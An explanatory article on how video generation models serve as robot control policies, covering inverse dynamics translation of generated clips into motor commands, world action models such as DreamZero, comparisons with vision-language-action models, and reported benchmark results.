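# Video generation models used directly as robot and agent policies

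## What does it mean for a video model to control a robot?

A video generator samples future frames given past frames and, usually, a text instruction. Most people know these models as tools for making short films from text, but roboticists also use them to control robots. The model generates a video of a robot doing a task, a further step works out the motor commands that would produce what the video shows, and the robot executes those commands.

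Suppose someone types "pick up the mug" to instruct a robot arm at a kitchen counter. The video model takes this instruction and one frame from the arm's camera, which shows a mug beside a plate. It generates a five-second clip of the arm reaching over, closing its gripper on the handle and lifting the mug. At ten frames a second, the clip has fifty frames. The arm has not moved yet, and the frames don't contain the joint angles it needs to make these movements. A second model therefore takes neighbouring frames and outputs the command that would move the arm from one to the next. For this arm, a command might be eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper. The arm carries out the first few commands, the camera takes a new frame showing the actual result, and the video model generates a new clip from that frame.

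Working versions of these pieces exist. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) uses a learned model to convert a generated clip into a sequence of actions, each made up of twelve numbers, for a mug-serving task in a simulated kitchen. The input is the desired motion of the object rather than a sentence. *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) runs the full loop for robots navigating to a goal. The robot executes a short sequence of commands, takes new observations and queries the video planner again, so it does not keep following an outdated clip.

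### Policies, demonstrations and bodies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. For a robot, the situation is usually the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. The action is a motor command or, more often, a short sequence of them called an action chunk.

The simplest way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, in which it learns to output the actions recorded in demonstrations. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* trained two standard policies this way to put a real mug on a rack, using 40 recorded trajectories. Each trajectory was sampled ten times a second and paired four camera views with the matching eight-number actions. A known weakness of cloning is that a small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrations never went, where the next error tends to be larger. Predicting chunks of actions instead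 of single steps reduces this problem, according to Kadam and Parsa's survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

Demonstrations mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while the system records. These data are precise, but they are expensive and limited to a handful of environments, according to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*. Kadam and Parsa put the teleoperated data behind π0, a prominent robot policy, at about 10,000 hours. YouTube alone holds nearly nine thousand times as much, with more than ten thousand years of video according to *Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024). Most of that video is irrelevant to the tasks a robot needs to learn, and none of it includes motor commands, but the amount available explains the interest in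 training robots on video.

Commands also depend on the embodiment, the body that a policy controls, including its joints, limits, sensors and cameras. Two arms of different lengths need different joint angles to follow the same clip. The navigation system above therefore turns video into commands with a separate model for each robot.

Four kinds of prediction recur in this field, and they differ only in their inputs and outputs. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai et al., 2026) writes each as a conditional probability.

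| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | frames so far, instruction | actions |
| Video generator | frames so far, instruction | later frames |
| Forward dynamics model | frames so far, actions | later frames |
| Inverse dynamics model (IDM) | frames so far, later frames | actions |

The mug system chains the video generator and the IDM. Write o for the frames so far, o′ for the later frames, a for the actions and l for the instruction. The rules of probability give

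p(o′, a | o, l) = p(o′ | o, l) × p(a | o, o′, l).

The first factor is the video generator. The second is an IDM if the instruction l adds no information about the actions once the frames are known. Averaging over all the clips the generator might produce gives the policy p(a | o, l), so a video generator with an IDM is a policy in the strict sense, even if nobody trained the pair as one. As long as the robot follows the clip faithfully, the video generator determines how it lifts the mug, and the IDM only supplies the commands.

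### Video diffusion in outline

Most current video generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them, trained on large sets of captioned clips. A separate network first compresses each clip into a smaller array of numbers, x_0, because processing raw pixels at high resolution takes too much compute. Training then adds random noise to this array over T steps, following a schedule β_1, …, β_T. Each step draws x_t from a normal distribution with mean √(1−β_t)·x_{t−1} and variance β_t. The main network, now usually a transformer, receives the noisy array x_t, the step number t and the caption c, and estimates the noise ε that was added. For robot use, it also receives the first camera frame. The loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖². *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin et al., 2026) gives the same form, apart from the caption. This loss measures how well the network estimates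 the noise added to recorded clips, but not whether the gripper in a new clip would really hold the mug.

Sampling runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise in the shape of a clip. At each step the network estimates the noise and removes a little of it, until a clean array remains, which a decoder turns back into frames. Different starting noise gives different clips, so the same frame and sentence can yield an arm that takes the mug by the handle or by the rim. A well-trained model will produce the two roughly as often as its training data suggest. Guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the effect of the condition, changes those proportions. In the common version, the network also learns to denoise without the caption, and the sampler combines the two noise estimates as ε_without + w(ε_with − ε_without). Setting w = 1 gives the ordinary conditional model, and a larger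 w pushes the clip further towards the features that distinguish clips with that caption from clips in general.

### Three ways to use a video model

In the mug case, the robot acts out the generated video. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) calls this "imagine-then-execute", and the best-known early example is UniPi, a system from 2023. Because the generator and the IDM are separate, the generator can learn from any video, while the IDM needs only robot recordings that include the actions. The drawback is that errors in the generated video lead to wrong commands.

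A world action model (WAM) removes the handover. It is a policy built on a video model and trained to predict both future observations and actions, though some WAMs can skip generating the video when deployed. One example is Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model with open weights, adapted from a model that had trained mainly on video. The company claims a record success rate on RoboLab-120, a leaderboard of robot tasks. The definition of a WAM is still unsettled. Lu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, also count the two-stage pipeline as a WAM, but the narrower definition distinguishes two rather different designs.

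An interactive world model takes an action at each step and generates what the agent would then see. It is a forward dynamics model whose predictions are video. The motor command is an input rather than an output, so a separate policy, a planning algorithm or a person at a keyboard has to choose it. Zhang and colleagues stress that a world model is not by itself a policy. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first used such models to check or rank a robot's candidate actions, and later as whole environments in which a policy improves by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

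These arrangements differ in which component chooses the robot's behaviour. When a robot acts out a generated clip, the video model has already chosen whether the robot grasps the handle or the rim. With an interactive world model, a separate policy chooses the action and the video model predicts the result. If the policy swings the arm through a plate, a good world model generates a video of the plate falling. A WAM chooses the action itself and, if it still generates video, predicts the result at the same time.

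One trained network can serve in more than one of these ways. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing video generator, trains it further on over 10,000 hours of robot video and adds a component for actions. The resulting system can generate the video first, the actions first, or both jointly. Calling a system "a video model for robots" therefore doesn't specify where its behaviour comes from, because that depends on how the system is run.

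### The contrast with vision-language-action models

The main alternative is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs robot actions without first generating a video for the arm to follow. Developers make one by fine-tuning a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can answer questions about a picture. The term VLA dates from RT-2 in 2023, which wrote actions as text tokens so that a language model could output them like words. Given our camera frame and "pick up the mug", a VLA returns the next chunk of commands. It does not simulate what other commands would have done.

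A VLA starts with knowledge of objects and language, but robot actions are its only training signal about physics. A video model has learned how scenes change over time but is weaker at following and reasoning about language. Kadam and Parsa take this diagnosis from the developers of UniWAM, a world action model (WAM), who have a stake in it. It is plausible but not well tested. Kadam and Parsa find that controlled comparisons with and without future prediction remain rare, and The Decoder reports that another survey identified no study comparing the different WAM architectures under identical conditions. When a new system beats an old one, the data, model size and training recipe have usually changed too.

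The border is also blurry. Of the 22 main models that Kadam and Parsa compare, two predict future observations. One of them, π0.7, uses a small world model to produce pictures of intermediate goals, but it still outputs actions directly, with the pictures as extra input.

Behaviour cloning and the video route both involve copying people, but the people are doing different things. In behaviour cloning they are teleoperators, who carry out assigned tasks with a robot's hands to record training data. The people in web video use their own hands and act for their own reasons, such as cooking, moving house or showing off. This difference is shrinking because VLA developers have started to train on video of people too, including 20,000 hours shot from the camera wearer's viewpoint for GR00T N1.7.

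### Early history, 2016 to 2024

Researchers used predicted video to control robots before text-to-video models existed. In *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion*, Finn and Levine (2016) combined model-predictive control with a video predictor that took actions as input. Model-predictive control plans a short way ahead, executes the start of the plan and then plans again. A real robot used the combined method to push objects, including some it had not seen in training. Ebert and colleagues returned to the method in *Visual Foresight* (2018). To search for a plan, the planner proposes many candidate action sequences, the video model predicts the future that would follow from each, and the planner scores each future by its similarity to the goal, as *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (2023) describes.

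Finn and Levine's system would now be called an interactive world model with a planner that chooses the actions. They wanted robots to collect their own data without human supervision, and their training data had no labels. Such a system had no obvious way to learn how a person handles a mug.

In 2023, *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, by Yilun Du and colleagues, introduced UniPi, which controls a robot by generating a video from text and then recovering the actions from the video. "Universal" refers to the problem that each robot has its own sensors and commands, so data from one are of little use to another. Robots with cameras can all share video, so a video plan could serve as a common format, with a small model translating it into each robot's commands. A year later, however, Yang and colleagues observed that most work still trained a separate video generator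 for each robot.

Yang and colleagues made the broadest claim of the period, arguing in a position paper that video generation could do for the physical world what language modelling had done for the digital one. They attribute the success of language models to three things: text can absorb a great deal of knowledge from the internet, very many tasks can be expressed as text generation, and the models can act on the outside world and improve from feedback. They argue that video could play the same role for tasks that are hard to convey in words, such as tying a knot. They support this with early demonstrations in games, robotics and science, but concede that generated how-to videos were still too short and generic to answer a user's question fully.

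The argument rests on an analogy with language models, which is weak in one respect. The text a language model generates, such as an answer or a line of code, is already the product, but generating a video of a hand tying a knot doesn't move any rope. Something still has to convert the frames into forces, and the analogy gives no reason to expect that step to be easy.

### Human priors and stated goals

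A 2016-style planner accepts any motion whose predicted end resembles the goal. A text-conditioned generator produces motion that resembles its training clips, many of which show people. People tend to lift a mug by the handle and keep it upright if it is full. They rarely clear a plate by sweeping it onto the floor, though that would often be quicker. A model's human prior is the extra probability it assigns to the ways people act in its training data.

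One argument is that controlling a robot through generated video must bring this prior back into the robot's behavior, at least in part, because a robot that carries out a prediction of what a person would do is imitating that person. But a generator can also produce motions no person would make, and the motion of a human hand in a video has to be converted into gripper movements before the robot can act on it.

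People who run robots usually want a particular outcome, such as the mug on the shelf, perhaps in under three seconds, rather than typical behaviour for its own sake. Goal conditioning means sampling behaviour given a stated outcome, which an operator can supply as text, as an image of the finished scene or as a target score. "Pick up the mug" is a mild case, and most of the ways of doing it that appear on film are ordinary human ones. If people in the training data seldom or never achieved a goal, when does a robot conditioned on it still act as a person would, and when does the conditioning remove the human prior?

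## How are actions recovered from a generated video?

A robot that follows a generated video can copy a person's way of lifting a mug only if the conversion from frames to motor commands preserves it. This conversion has proved difficult, and research groups disagree about whether the video or the conversion is the weaker part of the system.

### The loop

As in the mug example, the controller repeatedly samples a clip conditioned on the current camera frames and the instruction, translates the first part of the clip into commands, executes them, and captures new frames.

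VERA, a May 2026 system that Li, Kim and colleagues describe in *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), acts on only a quarter of the video it generates. Its generator works on compressed frames, each covering about four ordinary ones. It receives six compressed frames of history and predicts four more in 40 denoising steps. The robot acts on one of those four before the generator starts again. Acting on longer stretches made the motion smoother and at first helped, but beyond a certain length, errors accumulated between observations.

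In open-loop control, the robot carries out the commands for a whole clip without checking the result. This takes less compute and tests the IDM more strictly, because camera feedback can compensate for small translation errors. Some of the success rates below come from open-loop runs and would probably be higher if the robot replanned.

### Which part chooses the grasp?

Write o for the current observation, g for the goal that the instruction states, o′ for a possible next observation and a for an action. The loop then amounts to the policy

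π(a | o, g) = Σ p_IDM(a | o, o′) · p_video(o′ | o, g),

where the sum runs over all next observations o′. No robot computes this sum. It samples one clip and translates it, which has the same effect as drawing one action from π. The goal appears only in the video term, so the instruction can influence the robot only by changing the clip.

Suppose the video model assigns a probability of 0.8 to clips in which the arm takes the mug by the handle and 0.2 to those in which it takes the mug by the rim. The IDM's commands reproduce a handle clip 90% of the time and a rim clip 60% of the time.

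| Clip | Probability of the clip | Correct execution | Successful grasp | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Rim | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.84 | 0.16 |

The preference for the handle comes from the video model. The IDM causes the failures, and because it fails more often on rim clips, the ratio of handle to rim grasps rises from 4:1 in the clips to 6:1 among successful grasps. If the robot can try again after a miss, it ends up holding the handle about 86% of the time, although only 80% of the clips show that grasp. To reverse the preference, the IDM would have to translate rim clips more than four times as reliably as handle clips. Counting successful grasps is therefore a reasonable way to tell which grasp the video model generates more often, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the preference.

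For simplicity, the example assumes that a badly translated handle clip ends in a miss, though it could end in a clumsy grasp of the rim. Some IDMs, including the one in *EVO-WAM* (2026), also receive the instruction. The IDM's term then becomes p_IDM(a | o, o′, g), and preferences from the robot recordings could enter there too. The *EVO-WAM* IDM learned from failed runs as well as successful ones. Clumsy data that would spoil a cloned policy can still train an IDM, because a robot that drops a mug provides a valid record of which command produced which motion.

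### UniPi and its imitators

In *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023), Du, Yang and colleagues built UniPi from two video diffusion models and an inverse dynamics model (IDM). The first diffusion model generated ten frames of 48 by 64 pixels, spaced widely in time, and the second filled in the gaps to make twenty. The IDM was a small convolutional network that output seven numbers to control a simulated arm.

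In UniPi's main test, a robot arm had to pick up a white block, put it in a bowl to colour it, and then place it where the instruction said, for instance to the left of another block. The video model was trained on 200,000 example videos, with 30% of the instructions held back. On the held-back instructions, UniPi completed 60.1% of the simple placements and 46.1% of the ones that specified a relation between blocks. The best results among the four baselines were 13.2% and 9.6%. One baseline, a diffusion model that generated joint commands directly instead of frames, did no better than the others. In a second experiment, which trained on one set of tasks and tested on three others, UniPi scored between 45.7% and 75.5%, while no baseline scored above 21.7%.

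These margins are large, but the tests were easy. Whenever the contact signal came on, the simulator attached the nearest block to the gripper, so the IDM never had to close two fingers on a block. A script produced the demonstrations, so the simulated results are not evidence about human habits. UniPi also ran open-loop in every experiment, because generating a highly realistic video could take a minute.

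For their "real world" result, Du and colleagues evaluated generated videos without executing the plans on a robot. They trained the generator on 14 million captioned videos and a large set of images from the web, then on 80% of a set of 7,200 clips of real robots, keeping the rest for testing. A classifier judged from the last frame of each generated video whether the task looked complete. It passed 77.1% of the videos, against 72.6% for a model trained without the web data. This is evidence that web video helps a model generate plausible plans, though the gain is small.

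Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) soon tested UniPi on a physical arm in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, reimplementing it as a baseline for their own system, SuSIE. On three real tabletop scenes, their UniPi averaged success rates of 0%, 5% and 5%, compared with 63%, 20% and 18% for plain behaviour cloning. It did better in CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot receives five instructions in a row. It completed the first instruction 56% of the time and all five 4% of the time. An existing open reimplementation of UniPi completed the first instruction only 8% of the time.

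Black and colleagues blame the generator, which often produced inconsistent frames that caused the controller to make errors. SuSIE avoids the problem by generating a single image of the scene a short time ahead and using a learned policy to reach it. It averaged 87%, 50% and 88% on the same three scenes. The comparison is a little unfair to UniPi, because its original pretrained weights were proprietary and Black and colleagues had to use a substitute. But it does show that UniPi's method was fragile with the video models available to outsiders in 2023.

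### VERA

Li, Kim and colleagues, who had much stronger video models to work with, locate the problem in the IDM. Their video planner, which they describe as "untouched", has 14 billion parameters and descends from Wan, a family of open-weight video generators. They did train it further on 39,816 successful recordings of real arms from DROID, a public robot dataset, but only to predict frames, with no output for actions. The earlier training on general video helped a good deal. The same network, trained on robot video from random weights, had a prediction error of 0.40 on held-out clips, against 0.10 for the best pretrained version.

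The new part is the translator. In robotics a Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities, which gives the distance that each point on the robot moves when each command changes slightly. VERA's version works in the image. A network takes one frame and assigns to every pixel p a matrix J(p) with two rows, for horizontal and vertical motion, and one column for each command channel. A small change δa in the command then moves the pixel by

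δp = J(p) δa.

Take a pixel on the gripper of a two-jointed arm. Turning the shoulder by one degree moves it 4 pixels right and 1 up, and turning the elbow by one degree moves it 2 pixels up. If the pixel moves 8 right and 4 up between two generated frames, the shoulder must have turned by two degrees and the elbow by one. VERA does this for all pixels together. An off-the-shelf program estimates the motion v(p) of every pixel between the frames (their optical flow), and the IDM picks the command that fits best:

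δa* = argmin Σ ‖J(p) δa − v(p)‖² + λ‖δa‖²,

with the sum over pixels. The λ term keeps the command small where the visible motion leaves it undetermined. Pixels on the wall stay put whatever the arm does, so their entries should be near zero and a flickering background should have little effect on the command. A network that goes straight from two frames to a command has to discover all of this structure from data.

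Training J requires only frames, commands and the frames that followed, so in principle a robot can supply the data by moving at random. Li, Kim and colleagues consider this "self-play" one of the design's main advantages. They used it in a study with a simulated finger and added 401 episodes of random motion to the data for a simulated hand, but they trained the IDM for the real Panda arm on the recorded actions in DROID. It is still unknown whether self-play would be enough for a real arm.

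In simulation they kept the video planner fixed and compared their IDM with a direct one in the style of UniPi.

| Simulated task | Command channels | Direct IDM | Jacobian IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 2 | 74.4% | 92.5% |
| Four tasks with a Panda arm | 7 | 0% | 94.0% |
| Turning a cube in the fingers | 16 | 0% | 70.0% |

So a good planner with a poor translator can fail completely, and the problem gets worse as the number of joints increases. Some of the jump from 0% to 94% may come from using optical flow rather than the Jacobian. Li, Kim and colleagues also built a direct IDM that takes optical flow as input, and on recorded Panda motions in simulation it recovered the actions more accurately than the Jacobian version did (an error of 0.09 against 0.19), but they did not include it in the comparison of success rates.

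VERA was tested on a real Panda arm against DreamZero, a world action model (WAM), and π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). With simple instructions to push or pick up an object, DreamZero succeeded 90% of the time, VERA 60% and π0.5 30%. When VERA failed, the generated clip consistently showed the task completed, but the arm did not follow it closely enough. When the instruction required some reasoning, such as "push the button matching the wrench's color", VERA often succeeded, while DreamZero and π0.5 often went for the wrong object. VERA also found a button that was behind a wall and visible to only one of its three cameras, whereas the arm in DreamZero's generated video never reached the button.

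Li, Kim and colleagues suggest that training one network to output both video and actions dilutes what it learned from video. Their results fit this explanation, but they designed the test suite themselves, and the systems differ in other ways too.

A single planner, trained on video of both robots, also controlled the Panda and a 16-joint Allegro hand, with a separate IDM for each. From the same starting position, instructions to turn a cube clockwise and counter-clockwise produced opposite finger movements. The 70% in the table is for the simulated hand, and the evidence for the physical hand is recorded runs.

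### Tracking objects and tools

Some systems do without a learned IDM, at least for the arm's path. *Learning to Act from Actionless Videos through Dense Correspondences* (2023) introduced AVDC, which generates a clip and uses optical flow to track each point on the object. Combining these tracks with a depth reading from the real scene gives the object's motion in three dimensions, and geometry then determines how the gripper must move to carry the object along that path. AVDC needs no recorded actions, whereas the cloned policy it was compared with had 15,216 action-labeled frames in one simulated benchmark and 5,757 in another. AVDC can therefore also learn from videos of people, including a set of 195 that show people pushing things.

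AVDC copies the object's path and ignores the hand, which affects which human habits the robot picks up. If people in the training videos carry full mugs upright, the robot should do so too, but it won't necessarily copy their habit of holding mugs by the handle.

Object tracking is brittle, however. Cloth has no single rigid motion to recover, and a hand or gripper often covers the object at the crucial moment. Mi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TC-IDM*, therefore track the tool. Their system estimates depth for every generated frame and scales it to match a real depth measurement of the starting scene. A segmentation model picks out the gripper, and a tracker follows points on its surface through the clip in three dimensions. The system keeps the ten tracks that best fit the motion of a rigid body and solves for the rotation R and shift p that carry them from one frame to the next:

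min Σ ‖R xᵢ(t) + p − xᵢ(t+1)‖².

The system recovers the arm's next movement from the generated video and uses a small learned network only for opening and closing the gripper. When the video shows a human hand, the system estimates the hand's pose, and another small network converts it into finger positions for a robot hand. This method keeps much more of how the person moved.

Another variant uses the robot's own wrist camera. Because the camera is fixed to the arm, its predicted motion gives the gripper's motion, after a correction for how the camera is mounted. *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the camera's path from the predicted video, then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles that would put the hand in the desired position. This method depends on predicting the wrist view accurately, which may be hard. When Li, Kim and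 colleagues trained their planner on a single kind of view, its error was about three times as high for the wrist camera as for a fixed external one.

### Which half fails?

Two sets of experiments help to settle the disagreement between Black's group and VERA's. Mi and colleagues kept the translator fixed and changed the video generator. With the standard versions of CogVideo, Wan 2.1 and Cosmos 1, the robot failed all 81 attempts at nine tasks. It succeeded in 8 attempts with Kling, a commercial generator, and in 33 with a version of Wan trained further on robot data. Training on general video evidently did not teach these generators to produce robot motion that a robot can follow.

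In *StableIDM*, Li, Jing and colleagues (2026) did the reverse and gave the same generated clips to four IDMs. Grasp success rates ranged from 11.5% for a plain network to 53.8% for their own design, with the runner-up at 42.3%. All four figures are consistent with 26 attempts per IDM, which would put the top two only three grasps apart, but the gap between best and worst is too wide to be luck. Poor results can therefore come from either the video model or the IDM.

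Mi and colleagues also had the robot follow videos of real executions, which removes the generator's errors and leaves the translator's.

| Tasks | Following real footage | Following the best generator |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as closing a drawer | 28 of 30 (93%) | 21 of 27 (78%) |
| Medium, such as opening a drawer | 16 of 30 (53%) | 10 of 27 (37%) |
| Hard, such as hanging up a cup | 13 of 45 (29%) | 2 of 27 (7%) |

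On easy tasks, most failures came from the generated video, and the translator added few. On hard tasks, the robot failed seven times in ten even when following a perfect example. TC-IDM still beat the other translators on the easy and hard tasks, and AVDC failed all 45 hard attempts. On medium tasks, a simpler two-dimensional tracker did slightly better, with 17 successes. Mi and colleagues claim an average success rate of 61.11% for the full system, but their counts for the best generator total 33 successes in 81 attempts, or 41%.

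### How the errors arise

Some errors in the recovered actions come from physically impossible motion in the video. In *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?*, Majumdar (2026) observes that all current video models for robotics hallucinate in the same ways: objects duplicate, vanish, appear from nowhere or change shape, often after passing behind something. If the mug in a clip jumps two centimetres into the gripper, no command can reproduce that motion, but an IDM will still output one because it cannot reject a clip. According to *VeriTouch* (2026), a system named EVA addresses this by training the generator to produce clips that decode into smooth actions within the robot's limits.

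Even when the motion is possible, depth can be hard to determine. A clip from one camera angle can look right but leave it unclear whether the fingers are around the handle or just in front of it. Li, Jing and colleagues report that objects in generated clips often pass into one another, which makes the moment of contact hard to identify. Force is even harder to recover because it barely shows in video. VERA cannot account for it, and its translation of video into actions also degrades when little in the picture moves, as when a gripper tightens on something it already holds. The recovered actions may therefore fail to reproduce a person's gentleness with an egg, even if the generator has learned what gentle handling looks like.

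The camera may also fail to show enough of the robot. Li, Jing and colleagues found that the average error of their IDM rose from 0.142 on ordinary frames to 0.493 on frames in which the arm fills less than 15% of the picture. The three rival designs did even worse. Their system reduces the error by masking the background, using the direction of the visible part of the arm, and adding detail from earlier frames.

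Generating a video before acting also delays the robot. Generators no longer take the minute per video that UniPi needed, but they still run many denoising steps before the robot can move, and the scene may change in the meantime, for example if a ball is rolling. Motors also lag, so the navigation system in *Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* gives its inverse dynamics model (IDM) extra frames before and after the motion it is decoding. *TAPESTRY* (2026), which proposes a combined model, criticizes the two-stage design for requiring computationally demanding frame generation and compounding the errors of two models.

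Errors compound over multiple steps. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a six-step job succeeds about 53% of the time. Mi and colleagues show a robot folding a hoodie in six steps from a single generated plan, without replanning, but they give no success rate. Replanning helps with errors visible in the camera image, such as a gripper that has stopped short of the mug, unless the generator repeats its mistake in every new clip.

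Delay doesn't matter when the inverse dynamics model (IDM) works offline. VPT used an IDM to label unlabelled videos with actions, and DreamGen does something similar with generated videos, so that an ordinary policy can learn from them. When Li, Jing and colleagues added clips labelled this way to the training data of π0.5, its success rate rose from 35.3% to 52.9%. The robot then runs without a video generator, though its policy has been trained on whatever the generated clips showed.

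### Should the plan consist of pixels at all?

Majumdar, who has used Google's Veo video model to evaluate robot policies, gives arguments for and against predicting pixels. He points out that a robot gains nothing from predicting how leaves move in the background or the exact face of whoever comes through the door. Current robot video models also lose quality after 20 to 30 seconds at most, and predicting every pixel over minutes or hours seems very hard and unnecessary. The main alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun has long advocated. It turns each image into a set of learned features and predicts the features of the next image, leaving out what cannot be predicted.

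His case for pixels is partly technical. Predicting the next frames is an unambiguous task, whereas a model trained to predict whatever is predictable can satisfy that objective with useless features that are the same for every image. Researchers can also measure video quality directly, and they can generate several clips and have a vision-language model discard the bad ones. A video model that simulates the world to test a camera-based policy has to produce whole images anyway. But his main argument is commercial. Demand from film-making and social media will fund better video models whatever happens in robotics, much as gaming funded depth cameras.

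He expects video models to dominate for the next two or three years, and would bet on JEPAs becoming a critical part of robot world models within about five, probably alongside video. The commercial argument seems to me the strongest of these, but it also counts against video models for robots, because companies that make video for people to watch have little reason to care whether a gripper in the picture could really hold the mug.

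## What changes when one model generates the video and the actions together?

In the two-stage pipeline, the robot follows the clip because the clip is usually the only input to the inverse dynamics model (IDM) that specifies the task. A world action model (WAM) learns to generate the clip and the commands together. Its commands can depend directly on the instruction, so the robot may not follow the clip at all.

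A WAM learns the joint distribution p(o′, a | o, l) of the future video o′ and the actions a, given the observation o and the instruction l. The two-stage pipeline splits this into a video generator and an IDM, but the rules of probability also allow another split:

p(o′, a | o, l) = p(a | o, l) × p(o′ | o, a, l).

Here the model generates the actions first, as a vision-language-action model (VLA) would, and then predicts the video that would result. Generating the video first and then the actions can describe the same joint distribution, so learning that distribution does not determine whether the model uses the video to choose its actions or only to show their results.

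Suppose two WAMs each generate clips in which the arm takes the mug by the handle 80% of the time, and the robot arms they control also do so 80% of the time.

| Clip | Actual grasp | Actions follow the clip | Actions ignore the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | Handle | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Handle | Rim | 0 | 0.16 |
| Rim | Handle | 0 | 0.16 |
| Rim | Rim | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The generated clip matches the grasp that follows it 100% of the time in one model and 68% in the other, a difference that counting grasps would not reveal. But a model that selected the grasp first and then generated a clip to fit it would also match 100% of the time. To find out whether the video affects the action, an experimenter has to change the video and see whether the arm moves differently.

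### Four ways to build one

Nearly all these systems are transformers, which process video and actions as sequences of units called tokens. Attention lets each token draw information from other tokens, and a mask determines which ones. Much of a WAM's design depends on whether the action tokens can draw information from the future video.

DreamZero processes video and action tokens in one shared diffusion network. Other systems keep a large video network and a smaller action network, called experts, and connect them through attention. LingBot-VA arranges video and actions in a single sequence ordered by time, so each new piece depends on the video and actions before it. In mimic-video, a separate action decoder uses the video model's internal features while the video is still partly noise, so the robot doesn't have to wait for finished frames.

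Cosmos Policy adapts a pretrained video model to also output actions. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the designs in which video and actions inform each other.

These systems all do well on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations per task. Their developers report success rates of 98.5% for both LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, and between 90.6% and 96.8% for mimic-video on three of the four groups of tasks. Results on other tests are more uneven. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that LingBot-VA succeeded 86.4% of the time when the camera moved but only 40.9% when the background changed. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded 3.9% of the time with ten demonstrations per task.

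### DreamZero

NVIDIA's DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, starts from a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. The team added small components to read the robot's joint positions and to encode and decode actions, then trained the whole diffusion network on robot data.

The data came from about 500 hours of teleoperation with an AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms, in 22 places including homes, shops and offices. The operators did long, varied jobs instead of repeating a few tasks. Recordings average 4.4 minutes and about 42 subtasks. A second version was trained on the DROID recordings of a single Franka arm.

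Training keeps the video and actions aligned by giving them the same amount of noise. If z₁ is a clean compressed clip, a₁ its recorded actions, and z₀ and a₀ random noise, the network receives

z_t = t·z₁ + (1−t)·z₀ and a_t = t·a₁ + (1−t)·a₀,

with the same t in both. It learns to predict the directions from noise to data, z₁ − z₀ and a₁ − a₀. To generate, it starts from pure noise and follows these directions until both the clip and the commands are clean.

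DreamZero works in chunks of 1.6 seconds, each with 48 commands for the AgiBot. After the robot executes a chunk, the system replaces the predicted frames with the real camera images, which stops errors in the video from accumulating.

Ye and colleagues describe joint generation of video and actions as video prediction plus an implicit inverse dynamics model (IDM). Their formula for the IDM omits the instruction, but the actual network receives the instruction throughout. It could therefore learn to map "pick up the mug" directly to a familiar reaching motion without using the predicted frames.

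NVIDIA ran the evaluations itself, comparing DreamZero with π0.5 and with its own VLA, GR00T N1.6. The AgiBot scores measure task progress, which gives partial credit. On ten kinds of task that appeared in training, but in new places with new objects, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best VLA 27.4%. On ten tasks absent from training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%. The best VLAs had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, and VLAs without that training scored close to zero.

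On the Franka arm, Ye's team also counted complete successes on 20 tasks with verbs that DROID does not contain, with two attempts per task. DreamZero succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), GR00T in 5 (12.5%) and π0.5 in 3 (7.5%). DreamZero's lead in partial progress (49%, against 31% for GR00T and 33% for π0.5) is more convincing than its lead in complete successes. After further training on three specific tasks, DreamZero clearly beat the VLAs at packing fruit and roughly matched them at folding shirts and clearing tables.

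Smaller experiments on easy pick-and-place tasks suggest that DreamZero's advantage depends on varied training data and model size. DreamZero made 50% progress when trained on varied recordings and 33% when trained on the same number of hours of repetitive ones. A smaller, 5-billion-parameter version reached 21%. VLAs enlarged to match the two DreamZero sizes scored 0%.

A simple implementation was far too slow, taking 5.7 seconds on one GPU to generate a chunk that lasts 1.6 seconds. The team cut this to about 350 milliseconds, with four denoising steps, by splitting the work across GPUs, reusing calculations from one step to the next and reducing numerical precision. A variant called DreamZero-Flash uses one step and takes 150 milliseconds, or about seven chunks a second. It still needs two NVIDIA GB200 chips, whereas some VLAs run at over 20 a second on consumer hardware.

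DreamZero-Flash learns to predict actions alongside video that is, on average, only one-eighth clean. On table clearing, it made 74% progress using one denoising step, compared with 83% for the ordinary model using four steps and 52% using one. These results suggest that the robot can act without a sharp prediction of the future if it has been trained with noisy video.

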